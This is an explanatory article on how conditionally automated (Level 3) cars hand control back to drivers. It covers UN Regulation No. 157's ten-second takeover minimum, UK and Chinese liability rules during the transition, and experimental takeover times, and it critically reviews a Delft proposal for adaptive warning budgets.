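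Some countries want to tighten the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council made in October. Under these proposals, the car would gradually reduce its control as the driver takes over, and could take back full control if the driver was not controlling the car safely. Drivers would count as engaged only after an appropriate response, and could show engagement by looking at several relevant places instead of just one. That would fit the evidence on mirror checks better than a rule that drivers can satisfy by looking straight ahead.

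### Who is responsible while control changes hands

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge and protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives while an approved system is in control. The protection continues after a takeover request for a transition period, which has to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. It ends when the person takes control or the period runs out, even if the person has not responded by then. The Act does not itself set the length of the period in seconds.

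Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer pays for damage that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove exactly when control passed from the car to the driver.

The British rule gives drivers a reason not to hurry. With a ten-second transition period, a driver who switches the automation off after 3 s becomes legally responsible for the driving 7 s earlier than one who first uses the full ten seconds to look around. The drivers on the Gothenburg ring road would have had an ordinary driver's legal responsibility during most of the 15 s they needed to return to watching the road normally.

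The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) describes a system approved under Regulation No. 157 as performing the driving task instead of the driver. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues on similar grounds in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

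China is considering a comparable rule. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises a draft traffic law that would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automation was active, unless the company could prove that the automation was unrelated to them. A Level 3 system remains active during the transition, so the manufacturer would presumably be responsible for violations in those seconds. China's Supreme People's Court has already told judges that they may order companies to hand over complete driving data when the cause of a crash is disputed.

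### Few Level 3 cars on sale

The law is developing faster than the market. BMW and Mercedes are dropping their systems, and those from Volkswagen and General Motors are not due until 2027 or later, so a buyer in December 2026 has very little choice. Most of the next conditionally automated cars to go on sale will fall under the new Chinese standard or the new UN regulation.

The ten-second rule has had little testing by the public, because most of the cars sold so far could drive themselves only in slow traffic. At those speeds a car travels less than 170 m in ten seconds, and stopping is fairly harmless. Nobody has comparable experience of ordinary customers using automation at 130 km/h.

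### Are ten seconds enough?

The main text of the United Nations regulation gives no reason for choosing ten seconds. The closest research finding comes from the German insurers' simulator experiment, in which 90% of people who had been playing Tetris switched the automation off within seven to eight seconds. The best direct test, an experiment on the Gothenburg ring road, was published only after the rule was in force. All 30 drivers in that experiment took over within ten seconds.

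Both results concern the time people need to take control, which is shorter than the time they need to check the traffic. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a ten-second minimum gives most alert people enough time to get back to the wheel, but poor evidence that they will know what is around them by then.

Some people need longer than ten seconds. Among alert drivers, the slowest on the Gothenburg test track took 11.6 s, and one on an English motorway, who had no deadline, took 15.4 s. In Würzburg, people woken by a takeover request averaged 16.4 s. Customers who have never practised may also be slower than the participants in these experiments.

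### When the driver does not respond

If these drivers miss the ten-second deadline, the car starts to brake, but they can still take over until it stops. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another 9 s, so the driver has about 19 s in all. From 60 km/h, the total is about 14 s. Even the driver who took 15.4 s would have taken over before a car travelling at 130 km/h stopped.

The manoeuvre has its own dangers, because a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. The car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. A car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but it must normally wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it moves over, and the next lane may be full. Systems limited to 60 km/h may stop where they are, which is safer in a traffic jam than on a road where the jam has just cleared.

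How often drivers fail to respond to a takeover request matters more than the average takeover time. As an invented example, if a large fleet issued 100,000 requests a day and drivers failed to respond to one in a thousand, a hundred cars a day would begin to stop on motorways.

A car that can stop itself greatly reduces the need for the driver to react quickly, but only for hazards it recognises. If the automation misses an obstacle, it neither brakes nor issues a takeover request, so a minimum warning time does not help, and at Level 3 the driver may be reading. The car also cannot rely on its usual stop if its brakes have failed.

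A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may still make matters worse if the car can handle the next ten seconds better than someone who has just looked up from a phone. Teaching drivers of approved cars to look around first could be more useful than getting them to respond half a second sooner. That advice would be wrong for a Level 2 car, because its driver can't count on it to stop.

### The Delft proposal to adapt the time budget

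Most experiments give every driver the same warning time, and so did Mercedes, with ten seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, argue that a fixed time is too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. They propose that the car should instead calculate

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

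The buffer is the time left once the driver begins to steer or brake. It has to cover the manoeuvre and a margin that keeps the driver from feeling rushed.

To find a suitable buffer, researchers tested 57 people with a mean age of about 38 in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Three beeps and a message on the windscreen signalled the request to take over 7 s before the car would reach a crash scene. Drivers then had to move to the left lane, pass the scene, move back and return control to the car.

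Each person took over nine times, with no traffic, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and with a memory task at three levels of difficulty. The task was to watch a blue box move about and press a button when its position matched an earlier one. After each takeover, they rated their performance and the risk, and moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way.

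Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made every measure worse, including minimum time to collision, peak braking and the drivers' own ratings. A harder memory task lowered the minimum time to collision and the drivers' satisfaction, but had no significant effect on braking or steering. Neither factor significantly affected the time drivers needed for the manoeuvre after their first response.

Drivers who had a buffer of 5 to 6 s performed best and were the most satisfied, and Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of this length is about right. But every driver had the same 7 s budget, so the buffer was 7 s minus the driver's takeover time, and a driver with a buffer of 5 to 6 s was one who took over in 1 to 2 s. These drivers may have done well because they had more time left, or because they were more skilled or in an easier situation. The researchers would have had to vary the time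 budget to separate these explanations.

The preferences are more informative. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 s, and those who had taken longer wanted more. The slower group's median preference left 5.30 s after their first response and the quicker group's left 6.35 s. Liang and colleagues turned these two figures into a rule, which gives the following budgets:

| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h |
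|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s | 232 m |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s | 260 m |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 233 m |
| 5.0 s | 5.30 s | 10.30 s | 286 m |
| 7.0 s | 5.30 s | 12.30 s | 342 m |

The rule oddly gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 s almost a second less warning than one with a predicted time of 3.0 s. The paper also contains a smooth formula that would avoid this jump, in which the preferred budget is 6.14 s plus 0.86 times the median takeover time.

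The rule's budgets missed the drivers' preferred times by 13% less on average than a fixed 7 s budget did. The gain is modest, and 7 s was a weak baseline. Since drivers mostly wanted more than 7 s, a fixed budget of 8 or 9 s might have done about as well without any prediction. The rule was also derived from the same drivers' preferences, and none of them drove with an adaptive budget, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

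### Predicting how long a driver will take

The proposal depends on predicting a driver's takeover time before the request. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, using an experiment of the same design, also with 57 drivers. They used 466 of the 513 takeovers and excluded the rest, mostly because questionnaires were incomplete, equipment was faulty, or the driver took over before the request or forgot to press the button.

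They used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The simplest models used only the driver's characteristics, such as age, driving experience, trust in the automation and whether they tended to be patient or reckless. Other models added how well the driver understood the scene, or the driver's spare capacity, the difference between what the driver can manage and what the situation demands. The researchers measured both with questionnaires and eye-tracking glasses.

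Drivers who understood the scene better responded sooner, especially in near-reflex actions. Spare capacity mattered more for how well they then drove.

However, a car could not use all of this information, because the drivers answered the questions about the scene and their capacity after each takeover, when it is too late to choose a time budget. A real system would have to rely on what it can observe beforehand, such as the traffic, where the driver is looking and whether they are holding a phone.

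Such a system also cannot easily predict the slowest responses, which often seem to have unusual causes, such as a missed button or feet up on the seat. The buffer gives some protection against wrong predictions, which may be worth more than the comfort it provides. If the car predicts 3 s and allows 9.35 s at 100 km/h, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can take up to 7.6 s to respond and still stop in time, but one who takes 10 s reaches the obstacle before responding.

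### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm or return to what they were doing. They cite an experiment on two-stage warnings in which people preferred a gap of 7 s between the two warnings and paid more attention to their other task when the gap was 9 s. In another experiment they cite, drivers had 3, 4, 5 or 6 s left after taking over and preferred 4 s.

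Their own experiment can't settle the matter because the time budget was fixed at 7 s. No driver had a buffer longer than that, so the levelling-off they found between 5 and 6 s does not show what would happen at 10 or 15 s. Most of their drivers wanted more time.

On the Gothenburg test track, drivers given 18 s looked away more often after the request than those given 9 s, but they also steered with more time to spare. Some Stanford drivers were confused when they had 8 s but couldn't yet see the roadworks, which suggests that early requests cause trouble partly because drivers don't know the reason for them. A message such as "roadworks in 500 metres" might solve that better than a later request would.

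A later request could also break the law. Under Regulation No. 157, a car must issue a request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, so it may not delay the request for a quick driver. For a planned event at 100 km/h, it must allow at least 13.5 s. The Delft rule would require more than that only if the car expected the takeover to last longer than 8.2 s. Within these rules, an adaptive system could mainly give slow drivers extra time. In Britain, varying the transition period might also affect responsibility, because drivers with different periods would be legally protected for different lengths of time.

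### When there is no time to allocate

A car can only choose a warning time if it detects the problem early enough. When another vehicle cuts in sharply or a lorry drops its load just ahead, the car cannot give the driver more time than remains, even if it predicts that the driver needs 9 s. Liang and colleagues accept this objection. They intend their method for non-urgent situations, and expect the car to issue a request or act by itself immediately in urgent ones.

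The proposal therefore has a fairly narrow use. For an exit on the map, a car can give every driver 20 or 30 s with little drawback, without working out who needs it. Varying the warning time helps most in intermediate cases, such as when the car learns of roadworks several hundred metres ahead and can decide how much to slow down. A car 361 m from the limit reaches it in 10 s at 130 km/h, but in 16 s at a steady 80 km/h. The regulation already allows the car to slow down for a driver who is holding a tablet, which would add time that no change to the request could.

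According to GlobalAutoRegs, the October proposals for the new UN regulation would require a car to bring itself to a safe state, instead of starting to hand over control, when it detects that a sudden hazard leaves too little time for a transition.
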